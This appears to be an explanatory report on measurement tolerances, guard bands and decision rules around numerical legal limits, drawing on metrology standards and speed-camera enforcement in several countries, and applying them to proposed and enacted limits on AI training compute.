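# Tolerances, Guard Bands and Safe Harbors around Numerical Legal Limits, and How They Would Apply to a Limit on AI Training Compute

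## Numerical limits, measurement error and training compute

Many laws set an exact numerical limit, such as a maximum speed on a road or concentration of mercury in waste water. The instruments that check compliance are less exact, so enforcers need a rule for measurements close to the limit. Tolerances, guard bands and safe harbors are such rules, and engineers, police forces, tax authorities and arms inspectors all have their own versions. Several laws and draft treaties now set numerical thresholds for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, which is also hard to measure precisely.

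Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer finishes a run and reports 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6% under the limit. Inspectors estimate 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP from the data center's records, which is 5% over. Both sides may have worked honestly and competently, but the treaty body still has to decide what to do about a model that already exists.

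### Readings, true values and error

Both figures are readings, meaning measured or estimated values, of the amount of computation that took place. The treaty limits the true amount, which nobody observes directly. This is normal in measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) on deciding whether things meet a specification, gives the example of a steel block. People infer the block's length from the number on a micrometer closed against its ends. Inspectors of a training run similarly infer the amount of computation from electricity records and chip logs.

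Measurement error is the difference between a reading and the true value, and it has a random part and a systematic part. Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. If the inspectors work from power meters whose readings fluctuate slightly, some of their estimates will be too high and others too low. Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction. If the inspectors assume that the chips did more arithmetic per unit of electricity than they really did, they will overestimate the compute used in this run and in every other run on the same chips. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth, but averaging does not reduce the systematic error.

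OIML's guide assumes that whoever made the measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. That is a modest assumption for a micrometer, which has a century of calibration practice behind it, but a large one for an estimate of training compute, because much of the estimate depends on what the inspectors believe about the chips and how heavily the chips were used.

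Nobody knows the error in a particular reading, so measurement scientists describe its likely size with a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty and written *u*. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the true value lies within one *u* of the reading about 68% of the time and within two *u* about 95% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspectors put *u* at 10^24 FLOP, roughly a tenth of their estimate of 1.05 × 10^25. The range within two *u* of that estimate runs from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. The limit falls inside this range, which makes the run borderline. The developer's own figure does too, so the two readings are consistent with each other. On these assumptions, and without other evidence, the odds that the run broke the treaty are a little better than two to one.

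The two figures could also differ without any measurement error. The developer may have counted only the main training run, while the inspectors also counted later rounds of fine-tuning. More accurate measurement would not settle that dispute, because it would be about what the treaty means. OIML's procedures apply only to a quantity defined in enough detail to have "an essentially unique true value", and training compute does not meet that condition if the treaty leaves "training" undefined.

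The treaty body could be wrong whichever way it decides. If it clears the developer but the true value was 1.03 × 10^25, which is over the limit, it has made a false acceptance. If it finds a breach but the true value was 9.8 × 10^24, which is under the limit, it has made a false rejection. In factory inspection, the risks of these mistakes have older names, consumer's risk and producer's risk, because a customer suffers when a bad part passes and a manufacturer suffers when a good part is rejected. With a given measurement, the treaty body can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A better measurement reduces both risks but costs more, and OIML's guide lists measuring again as a possible response alongside accepting and rejecting. Metrologists can calculate the two risks, but the treaty's members have to decide which they would rather accept. The guide leaves the choice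 of where to draw the line to "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of being wrong.

### Why regulators count arithmetic

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it, comparing the output with a target and slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights). Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used in training. The limit in the opening case is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion.

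That total differs from speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster half as fast reaches the same total in twice the time, and a limit on training compute applies equally to both runs.

Regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute is a proxy for that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are much harder to detect, restrict or measure. A developer can also work out the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

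Training compute is a loose proxy for capability, though, and it is getting looser. Better algorithms and data make a model trained with the same compute more capable each year. Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting the model reason at length or try a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that compensates by using more compute when the model runs. Ansari concludes that compute limits remain useful as a first screen but are not sufficient on their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they choose a low limit.

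Nothing in particular happens to a model when its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, but a legal limit has to be set somewhere. A run at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is not known to be more dangerous than one at 9.4 × 10^24, just as a driver at 51 is not known to be more dangerous than one at 49.

### Limits in law and limits in proposals

The lowest compute limit now in force is the EU's. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption classes the model as a systemic-risk model, whose developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the number. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts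 and EU governments had asked for an update and tens of models were about to pass the limit.

American states use a limit ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. This wording settles at least part of the definitional dispute described above. It also covers integer operations, which the EU's text does not mention. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, has the same definition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers above the limit must publish information about their models and report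 critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The state definitions specify what to count but give no counting method or margin for error. In practice, developers report their own figures, and Ansari's hardware paper found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the United States or Britain. So far, few developers have had to worry about the exact figure. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said that a handful of models were above 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models pass the threshold, more will probably also be close to it.

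All of these limits trigger duties. A developer in California, for example, may train as large a model as it likes if it does the paperwork. The limit in the opening case prohibits the run altogether, and examples of such limits have to come from proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and tabulates their limits. Four proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues, give a number. The other four deal with verification and leave the number open. Three of the four that give a number have two tiers: a lower limit above which a run needs a license or monitoring, and a higher one above which nobody may train.

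| Law or proposal | Limit that triggers duties (FLOP) | Limit that prohibits (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | none | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | none | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | none | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 | Proposal |
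| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Proposal |

The state laws also count integer operations toward their limits. Two of the proposals also cap speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s for the proposal by Miotti and colleagues and 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre's. A speed cap gives inspectors more time, since a facility would need about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 10^20 FLOP/s and more than three years at 10^19 FLOP/s.

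No treaty with a compute limit is in force. Ansari's hardware paper, from April 2026, places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The proposed prohibitions range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference that is far larger than the 12% between the developer and the inspectors in the opening case. But negotiators settle where to set the limit once, when they write the treaty, while a dispute between a developer and inspectors can recur with every large run.

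Misjudging compliance would also have more serious consequences under a prohibition than under the present laws. A developer unsure whether its model has passed 10^26 in California can publish the documents anyway and lose little. Under a prohibition, it would have no such easy remedy after the run has ended. A developer could lose the whole run to a false rejection, while a false acceptance leaves in existence a model that the parties agreed nobody should build.

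### Words for the space around a limit

People use the word "tolerance" for several devices that work differently, and measurement standards add to the confusion by calling the legal limit itself the "tolerance limit". The differences are easiest to see when we apply the same numbers to each device.

A measurement tolerance is an allowance above the limit for possible measurement error. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a treaty body that took no action on estimates up to 1.1 × 10^25 because of possible error would be granting a 10% tolerance. Leniency is a further allowance that an enforcer grants by policy, even when the measurement leaves no doubt. An accuracy requirement sets how accurate a reported figure must be and does not change the limit. Examples are the EU's 30% margin for compute estimates and OIML's example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams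 for a one-kilogram weight.

A safe harbor is conduct that the law treats as compliant without further inquiry, though conduct outside it may still be lawful. For example, a California developer that puts the required disclosures in a longer document, such as a model's system card, is "deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish them. A de minimis rule disregards amounts or breaches too small to matter, even when they are measured accurately. A guard band is the gap between the limit and the reading at which the decision changes. It may lie below the limit, to guard against false acceptance, or above it, to guard against false rejection.

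## Guard bands: deciding when a reading is close to a limit

Measurement scientists have a standard method for judging readings close to a limit. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a body of eight international organizations, set it out in 2012 in JCGM 106, a guide that OIML publishes. The method depends on a decision rule, a written rule for how the uncertainty of a reading will affect the verdict.

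An inspector first calculates how likely it is that the true value is within the limit. One of the committee's examples is a regulation that allows at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per liter of waste water (ng/L). If the laboratory's standard uncertainty *u* is 0.5 ng/L and a sample reads 9.6 ng/L, the reading is 0.4 ng/L below the limit. Dividing that distance by *u* gives *z* = 0.8, which on a bell curve corresponds to a 79% chance that the water complies. At a reading of 9.0, *z* is 2 and the chance is 97.7%. At 10.4 the chance is still 21%, because water that is within the limit sometimes gives a reading above it.

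The inspector cannot decide whether to pass the sample from a probability of 79% alone, and needs a decision point, which is the reading at which the verdict changes. The decision point can be at, below or above the limit.

### Three places for the decision point

Under simple acceptance, the inspector compares the reading directly with the limit. If the limit is 10, a reading of 9.99 passes and one of 10.01 fails. Metrologists also call this rule "shared risk", because neither side gets the benefit of the doubt. For a reading exactly at the limit, either verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong.

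Simple acceptance is reliable only if the measurement is good enough. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, gives the example of a reading of 0.5 for a quantity that must lie between −1 and +1. Simple acceptance passes it whatever the uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty *u* is 0.1, the quantity almost certainly complies. If *u* is 2, the chance of compliance is 37%, and if *u* is 10, it is 8%. The problem is less severe with a single upper limit, because a reading below the limit always leaves at least an even chance of compliance, but with a very poor measurement the chance is little better than even. Laboratories therefore combine simple acceptance with a cap on uncertainty. For example, OIML describes a rule for verifying measuring instruments under which 2*u* may be at most a third of the instrument's permitted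 error.

Guarded acceptance moves the decision point below the limit, so the inspector passes only readings safely inside it. A common guard band is 2*u*. With the mercury limit, the inspector would pass readings up to 9.0 ng/L and fail the rest. A sample that reads exactly 9.0 has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, and lower readings have a smaller chance, so the risk of false acceptance is at most 2.3%. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made this band the default in ISO 14253-1, its standard for inspecting machined parts and measuring equipment.

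ISO has since changed the older default that JCGM 106 describes. The current edition of ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) replaces the fixed 2*u* with a required 95% probability of conformity, which raises the maximum risk to 5%. For a single limit, the band is now about 1.64*u*. The new band is 82.5% of the old one in most cases, according to *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips, 2015). Under the new default, the mercury inspector could pass readings up to about 9.2.

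ISO did this to keep the risk constant. Some parts have both a minimum and a maximum size, and if these are close together compared with *u*, the true value could lie beyond either one. When the two limits are only 4*u* apart, bands of 2*u* leave only the midpoint as an acceptable reading, and a part with that reading still has a 4.6% risk of being outside the limits. A rule that fixes the probability avoids this problem because the width of the band adjusts to each case.

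Guarded acceptance rejects some items that meet the specification. OIML's guide gives the example of a factory that makes precision resistors, of which 90 in every 100 meet the specification and 10 do not. With a narrow guard band of half of *u* at each end, the factory ships 84 resistors, of which only one is bad, and scraps 16, of which seven are good.

Guarded rejection places the decision point above the limit. Enforcers use it when they want clear evidence of a breach before they act. The committee's example from food safety is nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that some animals produce naturally. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per liter, and a laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if the probability of an excess is at least 95%. The laboratory estimated its uncertainty, 0.20 micrograms per liter, from ten test samples. Ten samples give only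 a rough estimate of the spread, so the committee multiplies the uncertainty by 1.83 instead of the usual 1.64. The guard band is therefore 0.37, and the laboratory flags readings of 2.37 or more for a confirmatory test.

### The radar calculation

Speeding tickets are the committee's other example of guarded rejection. The police must decide at what radar reading to issue a ticket when the speed limit is 100 km/h. Their Doppler radar measures speeds between 50 and 150 km/h with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading. Since a ticket may end up in court, they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was over the limit, which requires a *z* of 3.09.

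It is tempting to take 2% of 100, multiply by 3.09 and add the result to the limit, which gives 106.2 km/h. But the 2% applies to the reading, so *u* is slightly more than 2 km/h at a reading above 100. The threshold *v* has to satisfy

*v* − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02 × *v*

and therefore

*v* = 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 106.6 km/h,

which OIML's guide rounds to 107. The guard band runs from 100 to 107 km/h. It covers only the radar's possible error, and any further leniency that police forces show is a separate matter.

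The same reasoning works for any limit *L* when the uncertainty is proportional to the reading. With *u* written as a fraction of the reading (0.02 for the radar), the decision points are:

- guarded rejection: find a breach at readings of *L* / (1 − *zu*) or more;
- guarded acceptance: clear readings of *L* / (1 + *zu*) or less.

Anyone who had to be 99.9% sure that a driver was within the limit could accept radar readings only up to 94.2 km/h (100 / 1.0618). The band below the limit is a little narrower than the band above it because *u* is smaller at lower speeds.

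The formula for guarded rejection gives absurd results when the uncertainty is large. If the radar's uncertainty were 30%, the police would need a reading of about 1,370 km/h to be 99.9% sure of a breach, and at 33% no reading would be high enough. This happens because the bell curve is symmetrical and has no lower end. If *u* is a third of the reading, the curve leaves some probability around and below zero, however high the reading. The committee warns against using the bell curve for quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates are within a few *u* of zero. The two formulas are reliable for uncertainties of a few percent but need care beyond that, especially when the required confidence is high.

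### How the costs of error set the guard band

The radar example takes 99.9% as given. A police force could have asked for 95% or 60% instead, and the radar's properties don't determine which is right. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) treats the choice as a business decision that involves costs. According to OIML's guide, anyone with a suitable economic model who wants to minimize cost can calculate the answer directly. The guide does not include the formula for a single decision, but it takes only a few lines to derive.

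Let *p* be the probability, given the reading, that the true value is over the limit. Let *C_FR* be the cost of a false rejection and *C_FA* the cost of a false acceptance. If the enforcer finds a breach, this is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FR*. If the enforcer clears the case, this is a mistake with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *p* × *C_FA*. Finding a breach is cheaper when

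*p* × *C_FA* > (1 − *p*) × *C_FR*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_FR* / (*C_FR* + *C_FA*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the enforcer should find a breach whenever *p* is above one half, which happens exactly when the reading is above the limit. This rule is simple acceptance. If a false rejection is worse, finding a breach requires a higher *p*, so the decision point moves above the limit. It moves below the limit if a false acceptance is worse. The side of the limit on which the guard band lies therefore depends on which mistake is worse, and its width depends on *u* and on how many times worse that mistake is.

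Given a rule, the same calculation shows how much worse one kind of error would have to be than the other to justify it. Police who insist on 99.9% certainty are acting as if ticketing an innocent driver were 999 times as bad as letting a speeder go. ISO's current default for proving that a part conforms implies the opposite preference, that passing a bad part is 19 times as bad as failing a good one. The table uses the radar's figures, a limit of 100 km/h and an uncertainty of 2%.

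| How many times worse one error is than the other | Confidence required | *z* | Decision point if false rejection is worse (km/h) | Decision point if false acceptance is worse (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 | 101.7 | 98.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.28 | 102.6 | 97.5 |
| 19 | 95% | 1.64 | 103.4 | 96.8 |
| 99 | 99% | 2.33 | 104.9 | 95.5 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 3.09 | 106.6 | 94.2 |

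The threshold is not very sensitive to the exact ratio. Raising the ratio tenfold, from 99 to 999, moves the threshold by less than 2 km/h, while doubling the radar's uncertainty at 99.9% confidence would move it by more than 7 km/h. People who agree on which mistake is worse can therefore agree on a rule even if they disagree a good deal about how much worse it is.

The cost rule makes the strong simplifying assumption that every breach is equally serious, so a driver at 101 km/h counts as much as one at 140. If harm rises gradually with speed, wrongly clearing a driver at 101 does almost no harm, and most of the drivers whom a good radar wrongly clears will be only slightly over the limit. That is a reason to set *C_FA* low and put the decision point higher. But small excesses may also matter indirectly, for instance if people stop respecting a limit that they see others exceed. The formula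 cannot determine how much small excesses matter, because that depends on why the limit exists.

### Readings that are too close to call

A reading may be too uncertain to show with much confidence either that a limit was met or that it was exceeded. ISO's standard for machined parts has separate rules for proving that a part conforms and for proving that it does not, each with its own guard band. Readings between the two decision points fall in an "uncertainty zone", where nobody can prove either. If both rules required 95% confidence, the zone for the mercury limit would run from about 9.2 to 10.8 ng/L.

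The choice between guarded acceptance and guarded rejection is in effect a choice about who bears the burden of proof when a reading falls inside the zone. Under guarded acceptance, the plant must prove that it complies, so it fails with a reading of 9.5 even though it is more likely than not within the limit. Under guarded rejection, the inspector must prove a breach, so the same plant passes with a reading of 10.5 even though it is more likely than not over the limit.

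Laboratories can report that a reading is too close to the limit for a firm verdict. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes a rule with four verdicts. Readings more than 2*u* inside the limit pass, and readings more than 2*u* outside it fail. Closer readings get a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail", either of which may have up to a 50% chance of being wrong. UKAS gives an example in which the verdict between pass and fail is "retest".

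ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a separate standard on checking conformity, recommends planning for a second measurement from the start. Its two-stage procedure makes inspectors more likely to clear something just within the limit, but also slightly more likely to clear something just outside it. The standard allows for a result that is still inconclusive after both stages but has no rule for what to do then. A factory can set a doubtful part aside indefinitely, but a court or regulator usually has to decide, so it needs a default rule for inconclusive results.

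### One decision and many

A guard band controls the risk of error in a single decision, which is different from the share of wrong decisions across a whole population. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. In UKAS's reworking of the radar example, a threshold of 107 km/h gives a 0.1% chance of error for one driver whose reading is right at the threshold and about whom the police know nothing else. UKAS treats this figure as a share of drivers, concluding that only 0.1% "on average" will face false prosecution.

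Suppose the police use the same radar and the same ticketing threshold, 107 km/h, on two roads where only the drivers' speeds differ. On the first road, 10,000 drivers all travel at exactly 100 km/h, which is legal. The radar will show 107 or more for about two of them, and both tickets will be wrong. On the second road, people drive at either 80 or 130, so practically every ticket will be right.

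OIML's guide shows how a manufacturer can use knowledge of how its products vary to set a guard band. A factory makes ball bearings whose wobble must stay below 2 micrometers, and 4.2% of them exceed that limit. The factory wants bad bearings that pass inspection to make up no more than 0.1% of its output, and it calculates that a guard band of 1.3*u* is enough. Judged by its reading alone, a bearing right at the decision point would have about a 10% chance of being bad, but few bearings read that close, so the overall share stays at 0.1%. With this guard band, the factory also rejects good bearings that make up about 7.5% of its output. ILAC similarly warns that, in calibration, a rule that holds the average risk of false acceptance to 2% can still pass an instrument whose own risk is close to 50%.

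More verdicts are wrong when many cases lie close to the limit. Suppose the mercury laboratory, with its *u* of 0.5, tests 1,000 samples under simple acceptance. It will misjudge about 20 of them if the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 20 ng/L, but about 195 if they are spread evenly between 9 and 11. A limit can itself create such a cluster, because a firm that pays to reduce its emissions has little reason to go far below the limit. Error rates measured when few firms were near the limit may then be much too low.

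Knowledge of the population can also improve individual verdicts. If 95% of plants are known to be far below the limit, a single reading slightly above it is more likely to be a measurement error than the reading alone would suggest. ISO's standard for machined parts deliberately excludes such prior knowledge and uses only each part's measurement, so manufacturers lose some accuracy. There is a good argument for doing the same in law enforcement, since few people would accept that a driver's guilt should depend on how fast others drive on that road.

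### Where the method can fail

All of these calculations assume one well-defined quantity, so a guard band cannot settle a dispute over whether the limit covers dissolved or total mercury. It also protects poorly against uncorrected systematic errors. Suppose nobody has noticed that the radar reads 3% too high. With a correct radar, a driver at exactly 100 km/h has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a reading of 107 or more. With the faulty one, the chance is about 1 in 40, so the same guard band protects innocent drivers about a hundred times less well. Averaging several readings of each driver would only make the police more confident in a wrong number. The committee's procedure includes in *u* the uncertainty of known corrections, such as the radar's calibration, but not errors that nobody suspects.

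A guard band limits the risk of error as intended only if the estimate of *u* is accurate. If the police claim an uncertainty of 2% and the true figure is 4%, a reading at the 106.6 km/h threshold carries a 6% risk of error instead of 0.1%. The decision rule determines which side benefits from a wrong estimate. Under guarded rejection, a larger *u* increases the allowance, so a party under suspicion gains from making the measurement look unreliable or withholding records that would improve it. Under guarded acceptance, the same party loses from a larger *u* and so has a reason to help make the measurement precise.

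One remedy is for someone other than those involved to set the estimate. ILAC cites the World Anti-Doping Agency, which adds a guard band of 1.645 times the largest uncertainty that it permits any laboratory. The band is the same for all laboratories, so an athlete's result does not depend on the uncertainty of the laboratory that tests the sample. The drawback is that more precise laboratories will let through some readings that they could have shown to be violations.

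### Who chooses the rule

JCGM 106 leaves the choice of rule to policy, but accreditation bodies have had to be more specific because laboratories issue verdicts every day. According to ILAC, the recipients of a verdict specify the rule and therefore take the risk of false acceptance or rejection. If legislation mandates a rule, laboratories must follow it. ILAC also expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone measures, because the same reading can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, and once the reading is known, each side can see which rule would favor it.

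UKAS likewise has the laboratory and customer agree on the rule when they review the contract. But it does not let an accredited laboratory issue a verdict that ignores uncertainty, even if the customer asks for one and offers to accept the risk. UKAS argues that nobody can knowingly accept such a risk, because its size is unknown without an estimate of the uncertainty.

ILAC notes that some published standards already build a guard band into the limit. An inspector who then adds another counts the same uncertainty twice. ISO's standard on checking conformity advises against referring to measurement uncertainty, openly or implicitly, when setting a limit. A lawmaker can avoid the double counting by basing the limit only on what should be allowed and stating the allowance for error separately.

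ILAC's principle that whoever specifies the decision rule takes the risk suits a company that orders a test of its own equipment, but it fits law enforcement less well. The police receive the radar reading, but the driver bears the risk of a false rejection and other road users bear the risk of a false acceptance. An enforcer who picks the rule alone divides risks that mostly fall on others, which is a strong reason to put the rule in the law or treaty alongside the limit.

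## Speed limits: allowance for device error and police leniency

Police forces in Britain, New Zealand and Estonia decide for themselves how far above the speed limit a reading must be before they penalize the driver. Part of this allowance may cover error in the measuring device, and the rest is leniency. Drivers usually notice only the total, which determines the speed at which fines begin.

### Two allowances in Britain

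The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces, publishes the speeds at which it recommends each kind of penalty. Under its current *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (Hatton, 2025), the "device tolerance" in a 30 mph zone ends at 32 mph, but penalties normally start at 35 mph. The police could prove that a driver with a reading of 33 or 34 mph broke the law, but they will normally impose no penalty.

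The first 2 mph of the allowance covers device error. British courts accept a radar reading as evidence of speeding only if the Home Secretary has approved that type of radar. An independent laboratory tests production models before approval, according to the Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022). According to Hatton, a device may read at most 2 mph too high, or 3% too high at speeds above 66 mph. Devices in service are checked every year against equipment whose accuracy is traceable to national standards. Automatic cameras must also have a second, independent way of measuring speed, preferably based on a different physical principle. This helps to catch systematic error, because two unrelated methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

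The British allowance is based on a maximum error, whereas the radar example used a standard uncertainty to calculate 107 km/h. If an approved device never reads more than 2 mph too high, any reading above 32 mph shows that the driver was going faster than 30 mph, without any need to calculate a probability.

The gap between 32 and 35 is leniency. The table separates the two allowances for each speed limit.

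| Speed limit (mph) | Device tolerance ends (mph) | Penalties normally start (mph) | Leniency (mph) | Court summons normally starts (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 24 | 2 | 35 |
| 30 | 32 | 35 | 3 | 50 |
| 40 | 42 | 46 | 4 | 66 |
| 50 | 52 | 57 | 5 | 76 |
| 60 | 62 | 68 | 6 | 86 |
| 70 | 73 | 79 | 6 | 96 |

At every speed limit, penalties start at the limit plus 10% plus 2 mph. The device tolerance hardly changes as the limit rises, but the leniency triples. On a 60 mph road, leniency accounts for 6 mph of the driver's 8 mph allowance, and device error for the other 2 mph.

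At speeds below the level for a summons, the police can issue a fine with three penalty points or, up to a certain speed, offer a speed awareness course instead. They may offer the course only if the evidence would give a realistic prospect of conviction, so they cannot use it as a compromise when a reading is doubtful.

The council publishes its thresholds mainly for consistency. Each chief constable can set local policy, and cameras detect a large majority of speeding offences, regardless of the driver's circumstances. If neighboring forces treated the same reading differently, drivers might lose confidence in both. Hatton also argues that publication makes enforcement fairer and more transparent, and that the thresholds permit some deviation from the limit without any "additional and unnecessary allowance".

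However, Hatton concedes that publication has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers understand that they are unlikely to face action below 35 mph in a 30 zone or 68 mph in a 60 zone. This claim reflects the judgment of experienced enforcers, as the guidance contains no speed measurements to support it.

### New Zealand's policy of no tolerance

New Zealand Police, by contrast, said in reply to an official information request that they apply no operational tolerance for measurement uncertainty. The country's national measurement laboratory calculates the uncertainty during the yearly calibration of police devices, but the infringement notice gives the speed the device recorded.

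This is simple acceptance, and a police force that penalized every reading above the limit would wrongly fine many drivers who keep just within it. In New Zealand, leniency protects these drivers, because officers may still let a driver off depending on the circumstances.

The police removed their written guidance on thresholds in May 2021, after considering research on speed and crash risk. They wanted to reinforce the message that the posted limit is the maximum and to end an ambiguity that may have misled the public. Cameras must still be set to start recording at some speed, and the revised policy has a section on how the police set these "detection levels". An internal memo drafted in 2020 noted that some motorists had treated earlier camera settings as an informal tolerance, which suggests that drivers can infer a tolerance from who gets fined, whether or not the police say one exists.

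### Estonia raises its threshold

Estonia's police, like Britain's, separate device error from leniency. Their mobile cameras used to trigger fines from 97 km/h in a 90 km/h zone, allowing 4 km/h for device error and 3 km/h for leniency. In 2026 the police proposed raising the leniency to 6 km/h, so that fines would start at 100 km/h, as reported in ERR News' *Police to relax speed camera fine threshold*.

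The change took effect on July 1, according to *Politsei muudab mobiilsete kiiruskaamerate sekkumiskünnist* (Tähismaa, 2026). It applies only to the police's eight mobile cameras, but these account for about two thirds of the roughly 300,000 automated speeding notices in an average year.

The police said they made the change because nearly half of the recorded violations were in the smallest category and looked more like momentary carelessness than deliberate speeding, and they wanted to concentrate on high-risk drivers. They did not cite measurement error, which could hardly have justified the change. Tähismaa describes the device margin as the camera's expanded uncertainty, which by convention usually means two standard uncertainties. If so, *u* is about 2 km/h, and a driver at exactly 90 already had only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of a reading of 97 or more.

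*Pisipatustajatele armuandmine kärpis rikkumiste arvu poole võrra* (Raigla, 2026) reported that recorded violations fell by 55% in the first month, from 12,638 in June to 5,627 in July. The July figure does not show whether drivers responded. About half of the earlier violations had been between 3 and 5 km/h over, so the number would have fallen by about half even if nobody had changed speed.

Later figures are harder still to interpret. From August 1, a new law required the police to put warning signs 150 to 300 meters ahead of mobile cameras in towns and 300 to 600 meters ahead on highways, according to ERR News' *Warning signs now required before mobile speed cameras in Estonia*. Daily Baltic's *Warnings and higher threshold cut monthly speed-camera revenue by nearly €1 million* (2026) reported 2,939 fines in September, compared with 26,228 a year earlier, and attributed the drop to the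 threshold and the signs together. But the cameras had recorded only 12,638 violations in June, before either change, so something else had probably already halved the number. The police may have used the cameras for fewer hours, or the season may have mattered. None of these figures measures driving speeds.

The best available guess about speeds comes from Dago Antov, a traffic researcher at Tallinn University of Technology. Antov told ERR News that raising a speed limit by 10 km/h typically raises average speeds by 3 or 4 km/h, so raising the threshold by 3 km/h might add 1 or 2. Scaling the first estimate down in proportion gives about 1 km/h. Antov did not think the effect would be serious. The lawyer Indrek Sirk disagreed in Logistikauudised's *“Halvemat asja olla ei saa.” Kiiruskaamerate politiseerimine teeb liikluse ohtlikumaks*, arguing that raising the threshold signals to the whole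 of society that some speeding is acceptable. If some drivers then go faster while others keep to the limit, cars' speeds will differ more, which Sirk considers a danger in itself.

By contrast, Israel's police were sharply lowering their thresholds on high-risk roads in August 2026, and critics warned of mass penalties and limited rights of appeal (Hilaie, 2026, *‘Money machine’ or lifesaver?*).

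### The Finnish experiment

*Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety* (Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, 2012) examines a two-lane rural road in Finland where fixed cameras had triggered penalties only at 20 km/h above the limit. The threshold was cut to 4 km/h and the public was told. The study compared speeds before and after the change, both on this road and on a control road. Mean speed fell by 2.5 km/h, the share of vehicles above the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points, and the standard deviation of speeds fell by 1.1 km/h.

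*What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience* (Kallberg, 2010) reports that the road was 43 km long, with 13 camera stations in place since 2003, and that the new threshold applied from September 1, 2007. The share of speeding vehicles halved, which together with the drop of 11.8 points implies a fall from about 24% to about 12%. Average speeds on one 6.5 km stretch fell by 3.3 to 3.6 km/h, more than at the cameras themselves, so drivers were not merely braking for the cameras and speeding up again. The police did not have to process more offences than before, even though they were penalizing much smaller ones.

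The control road helps to rule out causes that would have affected both roads, such as the weather or a national trend. It cannot separate the effect of the lower threshold from that of the publicity, because the two came together, and a campaign alone might slow drivers by reminding them about the cameras. Separating the two effects would require another road with the same publicity and an unchanged threshold. An earlier report by two of the same researchers, *Tehostetun kameravalvonnan ja alennetun puuttumiskynnyksen vaikutus turvallisuuteen* (Malmivuo and Rajamäki, 2008), refers in its title to "intensified" camera enforcement as well as reduced tolerance. If that report covers the same trial, more enforcement may also have contributed.

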